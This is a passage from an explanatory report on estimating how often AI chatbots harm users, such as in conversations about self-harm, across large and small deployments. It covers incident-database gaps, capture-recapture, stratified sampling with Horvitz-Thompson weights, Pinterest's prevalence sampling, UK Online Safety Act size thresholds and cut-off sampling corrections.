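| Assumed share of harmful responses | 60% | 8% |
| Harmful conversations a week | about 31,000 | about 29,000 |

Annual exposure rose from about 4 million conversations in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The harm rate therefore fell from 60% to about 33%. The estimate suggests that each conversation was becoming safer, but someone looking only at total harm would conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

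If user numbers grew steadily, harmful conversations would have peaked at roughly 150,000 a week in July 2025 and then fallen by about four-fifths by December, a change the yearly totals don't show. About 80% of the year's harm would have occurred before August. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and reversal within a period.

Some of the inputs don't quite match the question. OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" conversations, and the models may do better on ordinary ones, which would make both harm totals too high. The 0.15% covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but the question also includes other self-harm, so the exposure estimate may be too low. OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement matter a lot for events this rare.

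Generalizing from a sample of the largest deployment mainly assumes that other services resemble ChatGPT. They must have the same share of users in crisis and the same share of harmful responses, and they must have improved in the same months. The assumption about timing is the hardest to accept, because OpenAI's release of a new model in August 2025 didn't change the models behind Gemini or Character.AI. In later tests, Liao and colleagues also found that products differed greatly in how they treated suicidal users.

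The assumption also matters more in the second year. Mengesha and colleagues put OpenAI's share of users at around 80% in 2024 (though their calculation starts from about 75%) and around 60% by the end of 2025. In the error formula, $1-c$ therefore doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, so the same difference between ChatGPT and other services causes twice the error. The researchers recognise this, but elsewhere they argue that trends are more reliable than single estimates because stable biases cancel out. This bias isn't stable, so part of the apparent improvement could come from applying ChatGPT's progress to a growing share of conversations on other services.

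Character.AI's reported monthly users grew from 28 million to 45 million over the same period, and the researchers suggest analysing such platforms separately because they are popular with teenagers. As of May 2026, Google hadn't published a figure for Gemini comparable to OpenAI's 0.15%. Until other companies publish comparable figures, the estimate of 4 million is one scenario, and recalculating it under less favourable assumptions would better show its uncertainty. The researchers rate their confidence as medium. Their simulation gives a 59% chance that exposure was rising while the harm rate fell, and a 10% chance that both were rising. In the other 32% of cases, at least one trend was too flat to classify.

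The incident databases contain almost none of this harm. In the AIID, the researchers found two matching incidents for 2024, both suicides, against an estimated 2.4 million harmful conversations, an inclusion probability of less than one in a million. Most of those conversations presumably ended far less badly. For 2025 they found 12 entries, representing between about 10,000 and 110,000 harms. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries that summarised a general pattern, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about suicidal users. The recorded harm rose by orders of magnitude because the largest company published a number, and it stayed low for other companies because they did not.

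### Estimate missing incidents from the overlap of two lists

If two databases have independently collected incidents of the same kind, analysts can use their overlap to estimate how many incidents both missed. This method is called *capture–recapture* because biologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch more and see how many are marked.

Suppose there are $N$ incidents in total. One list has $n_1$ of them, another has $n_2$, and $m$ incidents are on both. If being on one list doesn't affect an incident's chance of being on the other, the first list should contain the same share of the second list as it does of all incidents:

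$$\frac{m}{n_2} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}.$$

If two lists of 100 incidents each had 50 in common, the estimated total would be 200. With only 10 in common, it would be 1,000.

The formula goes wrong when some incidents are easier to find than others. In an invented case, of 1,000 incidents, 200 occur at large deployments and 800 at small ones. Each list independently includes 50% of the incidents at large deployments and 5% of those at small ones. These rates are close to the inclusion probabilities in the six-stage example.

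| Group | True incidents | On each list | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large deployments | 200 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| Small deployments | 800 | 40 | 2 | 800 |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 140 | 52 | 377 |

The pooled estimate is $140 \times 140 / 52$, or about 377, just over a third of the true number. Incidents at large deployments make up most of the overlap, which makes both lists look more complete than they are. Estimating each group separately and adding the results gives the correct total of 1,000.

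The separate estimates also correct the rates. Suppose the large deployments have 800 million conversations and the small ones 200 million, the same split as in the invented market between the five large chatbots and the rest. The true rates are then 0.25 and 4 incidents per million, a 16-fold difference. Rates calculated from a single list would be 0.125 and 0.2, which would make the small deployments look only 1.6 times as dangerous.

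Pooling can also make the estimate too high if the lists favour different incidents. For example, the second list might come from a small-business ombudsman and catch 5% of incidents at large deployments and 50% at small ones. The lists would then contain 140 and 410 incidents but share only 25, and the pooled formula would give about 2,300 incidents.

*Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) gives a real example of correcting each group separately. It covers ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among American military personnel from the period of the 1991 Gulf War. One list included 62% of the known cases among personnel who hadn't gone to the Gulf but only 34% among those who had. Before correction, the yearly rates were 0.57 per 100,000 for those who went and 0.38 for those who didn't. The separate corrections raised these to 0.76 and 0.44, so the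 relative risk rose from 1.5 to about 1.7. However, the result depends on the statistical model. The models the researchers compared gave estimates of 40 to 53 cases among those who went.

An evaluator can divide incidents into more than two groups. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) divides them by period or region and uses several reporting systems to estimate how many went unreported in each. An evaluator could sensibly divide AI incidents by type of harm as well as deployment size.

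Small groups make the estimates very imprecise. In the invented case, the two lists share only two incidents at small deployments. If chance had made it one, the estimate would have been 1,600, and if it had made it four, 400. About one time in seven there would be no overlap at all, and the formula would divide by zero. Chapman's correction for small counts avoids this by using

$$\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1.$$

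With an overlap of two, the corrected estimate is 559 incidents, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 50 to 1,070. The lower end is useless because the lists already contain 78 different incidents. The evaluator has learned little more than that small deployments may have many unreported incidents.

### Why two lists from the same news don't work

Dependence between the lists is a more serious problem, because collecting more incidents doesn't fix it. Two databases that rely on the same newspapers share the first four of the six stages (detection, attribution, recording and disclosure), so an incident that fails at any of these is missing from both. The databases differ only in capture and scope.

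With the 60% chance per stage from the earlier example, about 104 of the 800 incidents at small deployments pass the first four stages and reach the news. Each database records 36% of those 104, or about 37, and about 13 appear in both. The formula gives about 104, which matches the number of incidents that reached the news but is far below the 800 that occurred. For the large deployments, it gives 131 of 200. The total estimate is therefore 235 instead of 1,000, even though the evaluator has correctly separated the groups.

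The existing databases come close to this case. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and the OECD's monitor draw on substantially overlapping sources. Some databases also supply each other with incidents. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC, another incident repository, submitted 25 of the AIID's 657 incidents.

An experiment on AI agents shows how badly shared losses can distort the result. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed recorded agent sessions and shut down the relays for two logs at the same time, so both logs lost actions during the same outage. A separate ledger held the true count. With only the two logs, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the changes that the agents had left behind, which didn't pass through the relays, raised this to 269. (Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs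 because of problems with their data. If they count as failures, the success rate falls just below the 90% target.)

The experiment also shows that an estimate may be wrong without its interval becoming much wider. In one simulation, the logs were 20% more likely to lose the actions that the third record couldn't capture. The interval contained the true count only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. An evaluator therefore has to look at how people compiled two lists to judge whether the lists are independent.

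Matching causes further errors. Someone has to decide which entries on the two lists describe the same incident. Each missed match lowers $m$ and raises the estimate, while false matches lower the estimate and make the lists look more complete than they are. The OECD's monitor may split one incident into several if the articles appear more than four days apart. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they got 77 entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

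A news database would work better alongside a list that finds incidents by a different route, such as complaints to a consumer authority, insurance claims or hospital records. The evaluator should restrict both lists to incidents that either could have included, estimate incident totals for large and small deployments separately, and treat the result as a minimum if the same incidents tend to be missing from both. With a third list, the evaluator can model some dependence between pairs of lists, though Theodoro notes that the total still rests on an assumption the data can't test. If a user takes a small chatbot's bad advice and never tells anyone, the harm can't appear on any of these lists, so comparing them can't reveal it.

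## Design a sample that reaches smaller deployments

Evaluators can find unreported harms by reading conversations, provided that some of the conversations come from small deployments. They can use a random sample instead of visiting every small operator, as long as every deployment has a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

1. List the deployments, with a rough size and purpose for each.
2. Divide the list into *strata*, groups that the evaluator samples separately, by size and by risk. A companion app for teenagers and a vet's appointment bot belong in different strata even if both have 4,000 users.
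3. Take all of the largest deployments.
4. Draw a random sample of deployments from each remaining stratum, choosing a larger share where serious harm seems likelier.
5. Draw a random sample of conversations from each chosen deployment and screen them for harm.
6. Weight each observation by the inverse of its inclusion probability.

Statistical offices often combine the third and fourth steps. *Nearest neighbor ratio imputation with incomplete multi-nomial outcome in survey sampling* (Gao, Thompson and colleagues, 2022) describes this design as typical of business surveys. A cut-off sample stops after the third step.

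The weights in the last step come from the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, which estimates a total from a sample with unequal inclusion probabilities:

$$\hat{T}=\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Here $S$ is the sample, $y_i$ is the outcome for conversation $i$ (1 if it is harmful and 0 if not), and $\pi_i$ is its inclusion probability. A harmful conversation that had a 1 in 100 chance of selection counts as 100 harmful conversations. Across all the samples the evaluator could have drawn, each conversation contributes an average of $\pi_i \times y_i/\pi_i = y_i$, so the average estimate equals the true total.

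This fails if $\pi_i$ is zero. Such a conversation never enters the sample, so the estimate omits all the harm in conversations like it. Weighting can't fix this because there is no observation to weight. In the invented market of 1,000 chatbots, an auditor who can select only the five large ones misses 19,000 of the 35,000 monthly harms. The estimate also misses harm at any small operator that is on the list but would never let an auditor in. Gao and colleagues' method uses similar firms' answers to fill in missing ones, but it still requires every sampled firm to have some chance of responding.

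### How to divide three million conversations

Suppose the auditor of the invented market can screen 3 million conversations. Let $W_h$ be the share of all use in size class $h$, $r_h$ its harm rate and $n_h$ the number of conversations screened there. The estimated per-use rate is the average of the classes' estimated rates, weighted by use. For rare harms, its standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,r_h}{n_h}}.$$

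This is smallest when $n_h$ is proportional to $W_h\sqrt{r_h}$, a rule called *Neyman allocation*. With rates per million, $W_h\sqrt{r_h}$ is $0.8\sqrt{20}=3.58$ for the large class, $0.15\sqrt{60}=1.16$ for the middling class and $0.05\sqrt{200}=0.71$ for the small class. The auditor should therefore draw about 66% of the sample from the large class, 21% from the middling class and 13% from the small class. The table shows what the auditor would find on average.

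| Size class | Conversations screened | Harms found | Weight of each harm | Estimated harms a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1.97 million | 39 | 406 | 16,000 |
| Middling | 0.64 million | 38 | 234 | 9,000 |
| Small | 0.39 million | 78 | 128 | 10,000 |

The total is 35,000 harms in a billion conversations, or 35 per million. The standard error is about 3.1, which gives a 95% interval of 29 to 41.

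If the auditor forgot the weights, the sample's roughly 156 harms in 3 million conversations would give a rate of 52 per million, which is far too high because the auditor oversampled the small chatbots. Bonnéry and colleagues showed that unweighted estimates from a selective sample converge to the wrong value, but here the auditor chose the inclusion probabilities and can correct for them by weighting.

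Drawing all 3 million samples from the five large chatbots gives an estimate of 20 per million with a standard error of 2.6. This estimate looks more precise, but its interval of 15 to 25 excludes the true rate.

Neyman allocation uses the harm rates the auditor is trying to find, but a bad guess makes the overall estimate only slightly less precise. If the auditor assumed equal rates and divided the budget by use alone (80%, 15% and 5%), the estimate would still be right on average, and its standard error would rise only to 3.4. The estimate for the small class would lose more precision, because the auditor would find about 30 harms there instead of 78. The allocation can also account for cost. If a conversation from a small operator costs four times as much to obtain, the auditor should halve that class's figure of 0.71 before working out the shares.

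### Sample more deployments, not just more conversations

The standard error of 3.1 assumes all chatbots in a size class have the same harm rate. In practice the rates differ, and conversations with the same chatbot resemble each other because they share a model, instructions and filters. A thousand conversations with one small chatbot therefore provide less information about small chatbots in general than ten conversations with each of a hundred.

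Suppose the small chatbots' rates still average 200 per million but have a standard deviation of 200, and the other two classes are unchanged. The auditor can take the 390,000 conversations from a few small chatbots or from many.

| Small chatbots sampled | Conversations from each | Standard error, small class | Standard error, whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39,000 | 67 per million | 4.4 per million |
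| 100 | 3,900 | 29 per million | 3.3 per million |

Even if the auditor screened every conversation at the ten chatbots, the standard error for the small class would still be above 60, because the auditor would have no data from the other 890.

Statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which such clustering multiplies the variance. It is roughly $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of conversations from each deployment and $\rho$ is the correlation between two conversations in the same deployment. In this example $\rho$ is only 0.0002, but with 39,000 conversations from each chatbot the design effect is about 8.8. The 390,000 conversations therefore carry as much information as about 44,000 independent ones.

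The sample of 100 chatbots can also estimate the per-deployment rate, using different weights. Each small chatbot had a 1 in 9 chance of selection, so it counts as nine chatbots. The estimate averages 186 per million, with a standard error of about 27. With only ten small chatbots in the sample, the standard error would be about 60.

Adding deployments takes time, since each one means negotiating with another operator. An auditor who can cover only 30 small chatbots should still choose them at random and report the wider interval that results.

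### A working example from Pinterest

Pinterest draws a weighted random sample every day to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) defines *prevalence* as the share of views that went to such content, which makes it a per-use rate.

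For each item $j$, the system multiplies the number of views $C_j$ by a risk score $s_j$ from the company's existing safety models, after adding a small positive number $\epsilon$ to the score:

$$w_j = C_j\,(s_j+\epsilon).$$

The chance of selecting an item is proportional to $w_j$. The $\epsilon$ gives even items that the safety models rate as harmless some chance of selection. New items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so they can be selected too. A language model then labels the selected items, and the estimate divides each result by the item's selection probability. The risk score affects only which items the system selects, so a poor score widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate.

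Dobi and colleagues report that adding the risk score produced samples with 6 to 11 times as many violations as selecting by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can typically detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%. Prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is another reason not to treat incident counts as rates.

An AI auditor could copy this design, with a risk score based on a chatbot's purpose and safeguards, but labelling errors would be a bigger problem. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of views are violations and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content, about half of the apparent violations are false. Harms in the invented market are nearly 30 times rarer than the violations in that example. Even if the labeller wrongly flagged only 100 conversations per million, it would add about 300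 false alarms to the 156 real harms.

If $\theta_L$ is the measured rate, $f$ the false positive rate and $r$ the share of real harms that the labeller catches, the corrected rate is

$$\theta=\frac{\theta_L-f}{r-f}.$$

For very rare harms, this correction requires an extremely accurate value of $f$. Suppose $r$ is 90% and $f$ is really 100 per million. An auditor who believes $f$ is 110 per million would get a corrected rate of about 24 per million instead of 35. Having people check all the flagged conversations is safer, and there would be only a few hundred, but this doesn't recover the harms that the labeller missed.

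Pinterest samples from a log of every view on its own platform. This is the harder part of its method to copy, because no AI evaluator has a similar log covering thousands of operators. Pinterest also keeps the absolute rates for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can learn from its method but can't compare those rates with a smaller site's.

### When the sample contains no harms

Many small deployments will have no harmful conversations in the sample. If the true rate of harmful conversations is $p$ and conversations are independent, the chance of finding no harm in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. This falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about $3/n$ (the *rule of three*).

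For a small chatbot with 3,900 screened conversations and no harms, the limit is about 770 per million. A chatbot with a true rate of 200 per million would have a 46% chance of producing this result, so the auditor couldn't distinguish it from a large chatbot with a rate of 20 per million. To bring the limit down to 20 per million, the auditor would need 150,000 conversations with no harms, which is nearly three months of all the conversations on one of the small chatbots.

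The auditor therefore has to pool results from the sampled chatbots. If all 100 had similar harm rates and no harms in 390,000 combined conversations, the upper limit on the harm rate would be about 8 per million. That limit applies to the group's average, so one dangerous chatbot could still be hidden among 99 safe ones. Pooling companion apps with appointment bots would make this worse, so the strata should separate deployments by risk as well as size.

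For some questions, the rule should count deployments. Suppose a test reliably shows whether a chatbot gives a suicidal user a crisis line, and 100 randomly chosen small chatbots all pass. The auditor can then be 95% confident that at most about 3% of small chatbots would fail. Repeating the test a thousand times at each chatbot would barely change this limit, because the auditor would still have tested only 100 chatbots.

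### Ways to reach small deployments

Evaluators need both a list of small deployments and a way to see what happens in them. Most routes supply only one of these.

| Route | What an evaluator can get | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosts and model providers | Customer lists and amounts of use | Systems on operators' own machines, and often the purpose of the use |
| App stores | Public listings by category, with a rough idea of popularity | Websites and companies' internal tools |
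| Model hubs | Open-weight models, their modified versions and public demonstrations | Who runs the downloaded copies, and how much |
| Test accounts | Answers to the evaluator's own scripts | What real users ask, and any system closed to the public |
| Random audits | Real conversations, safeguards and complaints | Operators who keep no logs or are beyond the law's reach |

Cloud hosts could probably supply the best list for estimating per-use rates, because they bill customers by usage. But customer lists are commercially sensitive, so hosts would need a legal duty or a good reason to share them. App stores are easier to start with and suit consumer products such as companion apps. An evaluator who combines several lists has to remove duplicates, because a chatbot on two lists has two chances of being selected.

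Evaluators can use search engines to find services on none of these lists. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, found that children could still easily find pornography sites without age checks. Google and Bing have agreed to explore ways to make such sites harder to find, according to Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026). An AI evaluator could likewise search for phrases a lonely teenager might use and record the chatbots that come up. This method favours services that rank well in searches, so the results should supplement a random sample as a separate stratum.

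Test accounts are the cheapest way to examine a public chatbot. An evaluator can technically use them without the operator's consent, although the terms of service may forbid it. To turn the results into a harm rate per conversation, the evaluator also needs logs or a survey of users.

Random audits like those of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, can supply this. Medicaid pays clinics and pharmacies for individual claims, and a clinic may submit a million over three years, far too many to check. In California, auditors therefore check a sample of claims against the records and extrapolate the overpayment to the full set. The clinic must repay that amount or a related one, as Norris (2018) explains in *Sample Design for Audit Populations*. Auditors often stratify the claims by amount so that they can use a smaller sample.

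The method works because the auditors have a complete list of claims and the power to demand the records. An equivalent audit of a small chatbot would need a law requiring the operator to keep logs for some time. The audit would also have to protect users, whose conversations can be much more private than a bill. For example, the screening model could run on the operator's own system, so that the auditor sees only the counts and the flagged conversations.

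Some operators will be hard to audit even with legal powers. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a parliamentary committee, describes services that block British users or go offline during an investigation. Ofcom then can't begin the process of asking a court to restrict them, even though they could easily return. Ofcom also wants clearer powers over mirror sites, which carry the same content under another address. An evaluator should therefore date the list, save test results as they come in, and count operators who disappear as missing data instead of dropping them.

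### The dispute over size thresholds

People in the UK have argued for years about whether duties to publish safety data should depend on a service's size or its risk. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content (Woodhouse, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). These duties apply to services of any size, but the most popular services have further duties, including publishing transparency reports. The threshold for these further duties is 3, 7 or 34 million monthly UK users, depending on the service's type and features, according to Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026).

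A minister told MPs that the government expected the Online Safety Act to cover more than 100,000 services (Hansard, *Draft Online Safety Act 2023*, 2025). Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* lists 39 that have further duties under the Act, or fewer than 1 in 2,500. One is ChatGPT's search function, though Ofcom notes that the listing doesn't cover everything the chatbot does. Anyone who relies on the mandatory transparency reports to study online harm will therefore have a cut-off sample.

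Parliament had tried to avoid this. In July 2023 Baroness Morgan of Cotes persuaded the House of Lords to change an "and" to "or" in the Online Safety Bill, so that ministers could set a threshold based on a service's features alone. But the next government followed Ofcom's advice and put a minimum number of users in every threshold. According to UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2025), the Lords voted 86 to 55 in February 2025 to regret the omission of small, high-risk platforms, but the thresholds still took effect.

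In the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2025), the minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, argued for proportionality. She said that content spreads more widely on services with more users, and that the Act required ministers to consider how widely it spreads. A threshold based on features could have caught hundreds of small services that pose little risk. The government had looked for a workable way to include only the small but risky services but hadn't found one. She said these services still had to deal with illegal content, and that Ofcom had set up a task force to supervise them.

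Lord Clement-Jones, who proposed the motion of regret, argued that suicide forums and racist sites can do severe harm with few users. The thresholds exempt such sites from the duties to publish transparency reports and enforce their own terms of service. He also objected that thresholds based on size could include large services that most people consider safe, such as Wikipedia. Wikipedia is currently on Ofcom's list of services close to the top threshold, but being on that list carries no extra duties. In the Commons, one MP proposed a risk-based rule to include every service that lets users livestream, because of the danger of child sexual abuse.

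A later case supports part of each argument. Ofcom fined the provider of a suicide forum £950,000 for failing to meet its duties on illegal content. *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement* (Antoniou, 2026) reports that the forum had been cited in connection with more than 130 deaths in the UK. Such a toll would be hard to guess from a service's number of users, so size is a poor guide to the worst harms. But Ofcom could act without putting the forum on the register, as the minister had said. The case is weak evidence about small services in general, because Ofcom pursued this forum because of the harm already linked to it.

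The proportionality objection is much weaker against sampling than against permanent duties. If a regulator examined 100 of the 900 small chatbots in the invented market each year, an operator would face an audit about once every nine years. The regulator also wouldn't need a legal definition of "small but risky" that works in every case, since a mistaken risk score makes a random sample less precise but doesn't bias it. Sampling based only on risk would have the opposite problem to sampling based only on size, because a regulator that examined only notorious small services would greatly overestimate the harm at the others.

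### Does activity move to unmonitored services?

Lord Clement-Jones also argued that harmful activity moves to services with lighter rules. If so, a sample of large services becomes less representative once regulators start watching the large ones.

Businesses respond to such thresholds. In Spain, a special tax unit monitors firms that report more than €6 million in revenue. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found that firms bunched just below this line to avoid the stricter enforcement. These firms reported about €101,000 (1.7%) less revenue on average, according to an earlier version of the study. This is evidence that firms adjust the size they report, not that customers move to smaller firms. AI services often count their own users, so a regulator should check for an unusual number of services just below a threshold.

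Evidence that users move comes mainly from the UK's age checks for pornography. The checks apply to services of every size, so they show users moving from sites that comply to sites that don't, and the sites that don't comply aren't necessarily smaller. Pornhub, the largest site, reported a 77% fall in UK visitors (BBC, *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*). The Washington Post looked at the 90 most visited sites and found that the 14 without age checks had gained traffic, in some cases tripling it in a year (reported in PC Gamer, *Age verification legislation is tanking traffic to sites that comply*). Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* also notes sharp falls at many sites with checks.

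The fall in Pornhub's British traffic overstates how many users moved elsewhere, because some hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN) and are no longer counted as British. A security researcher told the BBC that one VPN provider's downloads rose by 1,800%. Other users seem to have given up. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026) reports that 8% of children in Ofcom's research tried to visit pornography services, and half of those reached only sites with age checks, often very briefly.

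The Washington Post's figures could also understate the movement, because they come from a cut-off sample of the 90 most visited sites. That sample would miss any users who spread out among the rest. Pornhub's owner, which opposes the rules, cites an estimate of 240,000 adult platforms. Ofcom had opened investigations into providers of 88 adult services by July 2026.

Operators sometimes send their users to other services. Two file-sharing services that Ofcom was investigating over child sexual abuse material redirected their users to a third, Pixeldrain, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom updates enforcement programme on CSAM risks in file-sharing services*.

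The invented market shows how the statistics would change if users left large AI services that tightened their rules, though none of this measures how often users do so. Suppose new filters cut the harms at the five large chatbots from 16,000 to 8,000 a month, but 6,000 of those harms move to small chatbots. An auditor of the five would report that harm had halved, while the total would have fallen from 35,000 to 33,000, or about 6%. To detect this, an evaluator should sample small deployments before and after the change, and draw the second sample from a new list that can include services launched since the first.

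## Correct estimates from a sample of the largest deployments

An auditor who has data only from the largest deployments can't correct the estimate by reweighting those data alone. Suppose two markets have the same five large chatbots, but the smaller chatbots average 95 harms per million conversations in one market and 20 in the other. The auditor would collect identical data in both, so any formula that used only those data would give both markets the same harm rate, which would be wrong for at least one of them. Horvitz–Thompson weights fail for this reason, and *Small area estimation methods under cut-off sampling* points out that any other estimator that relies only on how the sample was drawn fails too.

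A correction therefore has to assume something about the excluded group. The table shows the estimates from four corrections in the invented market of 1,000 chatbots, where the true per-use rate is 35 harms per million conversations and the five large chatbots have a rate of 20.

| Correction | Data needed besides the five large chatbots | Estimated rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio estimation | Total use | 20 |
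| Post-stratification | Share of all use for each purpose | 35 at best |
| Size trend | Total use by size class, and harm data from middling chatbots | 32 |
| Follow-up sample | Some conversations from chatbots of every size | 35 on average |

### Apply the observed rate to the missing use

Ratio estimation scales up the sample's total to allow for the units it leaves out. If $T_{in}$ is the harm in the sample, the estimate for the whole market is

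$$\hat{T}=(1+\tilde{\delta})\,T_{in},$$

where $\tilde{\delta}$ is the statistician's guess at the ratio of excluded harm to included harm. Benedetti, Bee and Espa (2010), in *A Framework for Cut-off Sampling in Business Survey Design*, show that the bias is $(\tilde{\delta}-\delta)\,T_{in}$, where $\delta$ is the true ratio.

An AI auditor who doesn't know the ratio of harms can use the ratio of conversations. In the invented market this is 0.25, while the true ratio of harms is about 1.19. Using 0.25 accounts for the missing use but assumes that it has the same rate of harm as the large chatbots, so the estimate is still 20 per million.

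Statistical offices get much better results because their $\tilde{\delta}$ often comes from a recent full count of the same variable. Benedetti and colleagues tested their method on Italy's 2,211 slaughterhouses, which the national statistical office counts in full every year. Their design surveyed the 280 most important slaughterhouses, sampled 34 of another 208 and ignored the remaining 1,723. For the same precision, the office's existing design would have needed 866 slaughterhouses instead of 314.

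They also checked how quickly the ratio goes out of date by estimating the 2001 totals from earlier counts. With the 2000 count, each additional animal left out added about 0.05 animals to the error for cattle, but 0.63 for horses and their relatives. With the 1999 count, the figures rose to 0.15 and 0.97. An old ratio was tolerable for cattle but nearly useless for horses, which are a much smaller business. AI harms are also rare, and nobody has counted them across a whole market.

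*Cut-off Sampling and Total Survey Error*, a letter about the Italian study, argues that cut-off sampling with a ratio estimator can often be the most accurate option for surveys dominated by a few large businesses. That is plausible when the excluded firms are a small part of the total and someone has measured them before.

Elisson and Elvers tested two ways to predict turnover for a size class that statisticians haven't surveyed. They estimated the turnover of Swedish firms with 10 to 19 employees from that of firms with 20 to 49, then compared the results with tax data. The first method assumed that both groups had the same turnover per employee. The second multiplied this estimate by the previous year's ratio between the two groups, except for new firms, which had no earlier data.

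| Industry | Error assuming the same turnover per employee | Error using last year's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Textiles | −3% | −18% |
| Leather | −45% | −42% |
| Pulp and paper | +7% | +7% |
| Fabricated metal products | +8% | +2% |
| Motor vehicles | −8% | +0.1% |

The simple assumption was within 10% in four industries and missed almost half of the turnover in leather. The size classes in those industries were also neighbouring, whereas a large chatbot in the invented market has almost 3,000 times as many conversations as a small one, so the assumption could be further off. An auditor who has data on the medium-sized chatbots should at least apply their rate to the small ones, rather than the whole sample's rate. This gives 28 per million.

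### Match the sample to known totals

If harm depends on what people use chatbots for, the auditor can correct for differences in purpose. *Post-stratification* divides the sampled conversations into groups and weights each group by its share of all use:

$$\hat{R}=\sum_g S_g\,r_g.$$

Here $S_g$ is the share of the whole market's conversations that have purpose $g$, and $r_g$ is the sample's harm rate for that purpose.

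In the earlier example, companionship conversations cause 210 harms per million and all others cause 10, whatever the size of the chatbot. Companionship then makes up 12.5% of all conversations but only 5% of those at the large chatbots. The estimate is

$$0.125\times 210+0.875\times 10=35.$$

The auditor gets the right answer without seeing any small chatbots. But the 12.5% has to come from another source, such as a survey of users, and each percentage point of error in it changes the estimate by 2 per million. The estimate is also noisier, with a standard error of about 5 per million instead of 2.6. If the auditor screens 3 million conversations at the large chatbots, only about 150,000 are companionship conversations, and each of these now gets two and a half times its original weight.

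Post-stratification assumes that conversations with the same purpose are equally risky at large and small chatbots. If conversations for each purpose were instead twice as likely to be harmful at the 995 smaller chatbots as at the large ones, and the smaller chatbots' overall rate were still 95 per million, companionship would make up only 7.75% of all conversations. The method would then give an estimate of about 26 per million, which removes a little more than a third of the error.

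*Calibration* extends the idea to several characteristics at once, such as purpose, language and age. The auditor may know how many conversations are in Spanish and how many involve teenagers without knowing how many are both. Let $w_j$ be the original weight of conversation $j$, $x_j$ its characteristics and $X$ their known totals in the market. Calibration chooses new weights $h_j$ that minimise

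$$\sum_j\frac{(h_j-w_j)^2}{w_j}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j h_j x_j=X.$$

The new weights stay as close as possible to the old ones while making the weighted sample match the known totals. For example, if teenagers are underrepresented, their conversations get more weight.

Calibration has the same effect as fitting a linear regression in the sample and using it to predict the excluded group. According to *Small area estimation methods under cut-off sampling*, the remaining bias depends on the difference between the excluded group's true total and this prediction. The estimate can therefore still be accurate when the excluded group has very different users, as long as the relationship between users' characteristics and harm is the same. This is a weaker assumption than equal harm rates, but it still can't be tested with the sample.

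Haziza and colleagues found that the bias falls strongly if statisticians use both information related to the outcome and information related to a unit's chance of being in the sample. For AI, examples are a deployment's purpose and its size, respectively. However, an auditor with data only from large chatbots can't calibrate on size, because the sample has no conversations from small chatbots to weight more heavily. The auditor would need a substitute for size that varies within the sample, such as whether a service has age checks.

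Large operators may also refuse to cooperate, which creates a second gap. Dickson, Espa and Fattorini (2019), in *Double-calibration estimators accounting for under-coverage and nonresponse in socio-economic surveys*, correct for both gaps with

$$\hat{T}=\hat{b}^{\top}X_B+\hat{d}^{\top}(Z-\hat{Z}_B).$$

In AI terms, the first part estimates harm at all the large deployments from those that cooperated. It uses characteristics whose totals $X_B$ are known for all large deployments, such as published user numbers. The second part adds the expected harm at the excluded deployments, based on other characteristics whose totals are known for the whole market ($Z$) and estimated for the large deployments ($\hat{Z}_B$). The method doesn't need a list of the excluded deployments, which is an advantage because nobody has one.

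The estimate is nearly unbiased if three conditions hold. The relationship between harm and the first set of characteristics must be the same at operators that cooperate and operators that refuse. The relationship between harm and the second set must be the same at cooperating operators as at large operators generally, and the same at large operators as in the excluded group. In simulations by Dickson and colleagues, the bias was only about 1% even when the characteristics were weakly correlated with the outcome. But they generated the simulated populations to meet all three conditions, so the simulations confirm the mathematics and provide no evidence that real populations meet the conditions.

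They also estimated average household income in Denmark from a survey that left out about 16% of households and got no response from 63% of those it sampled. Their estimate of €43,492 was 1.6% below the official figure. This is encouraging, but the estimate had a relative error of about 5%, so some of the agreement may be luck. They give no uncorrected estimate, which makes it hard to tell how much the correction helped.

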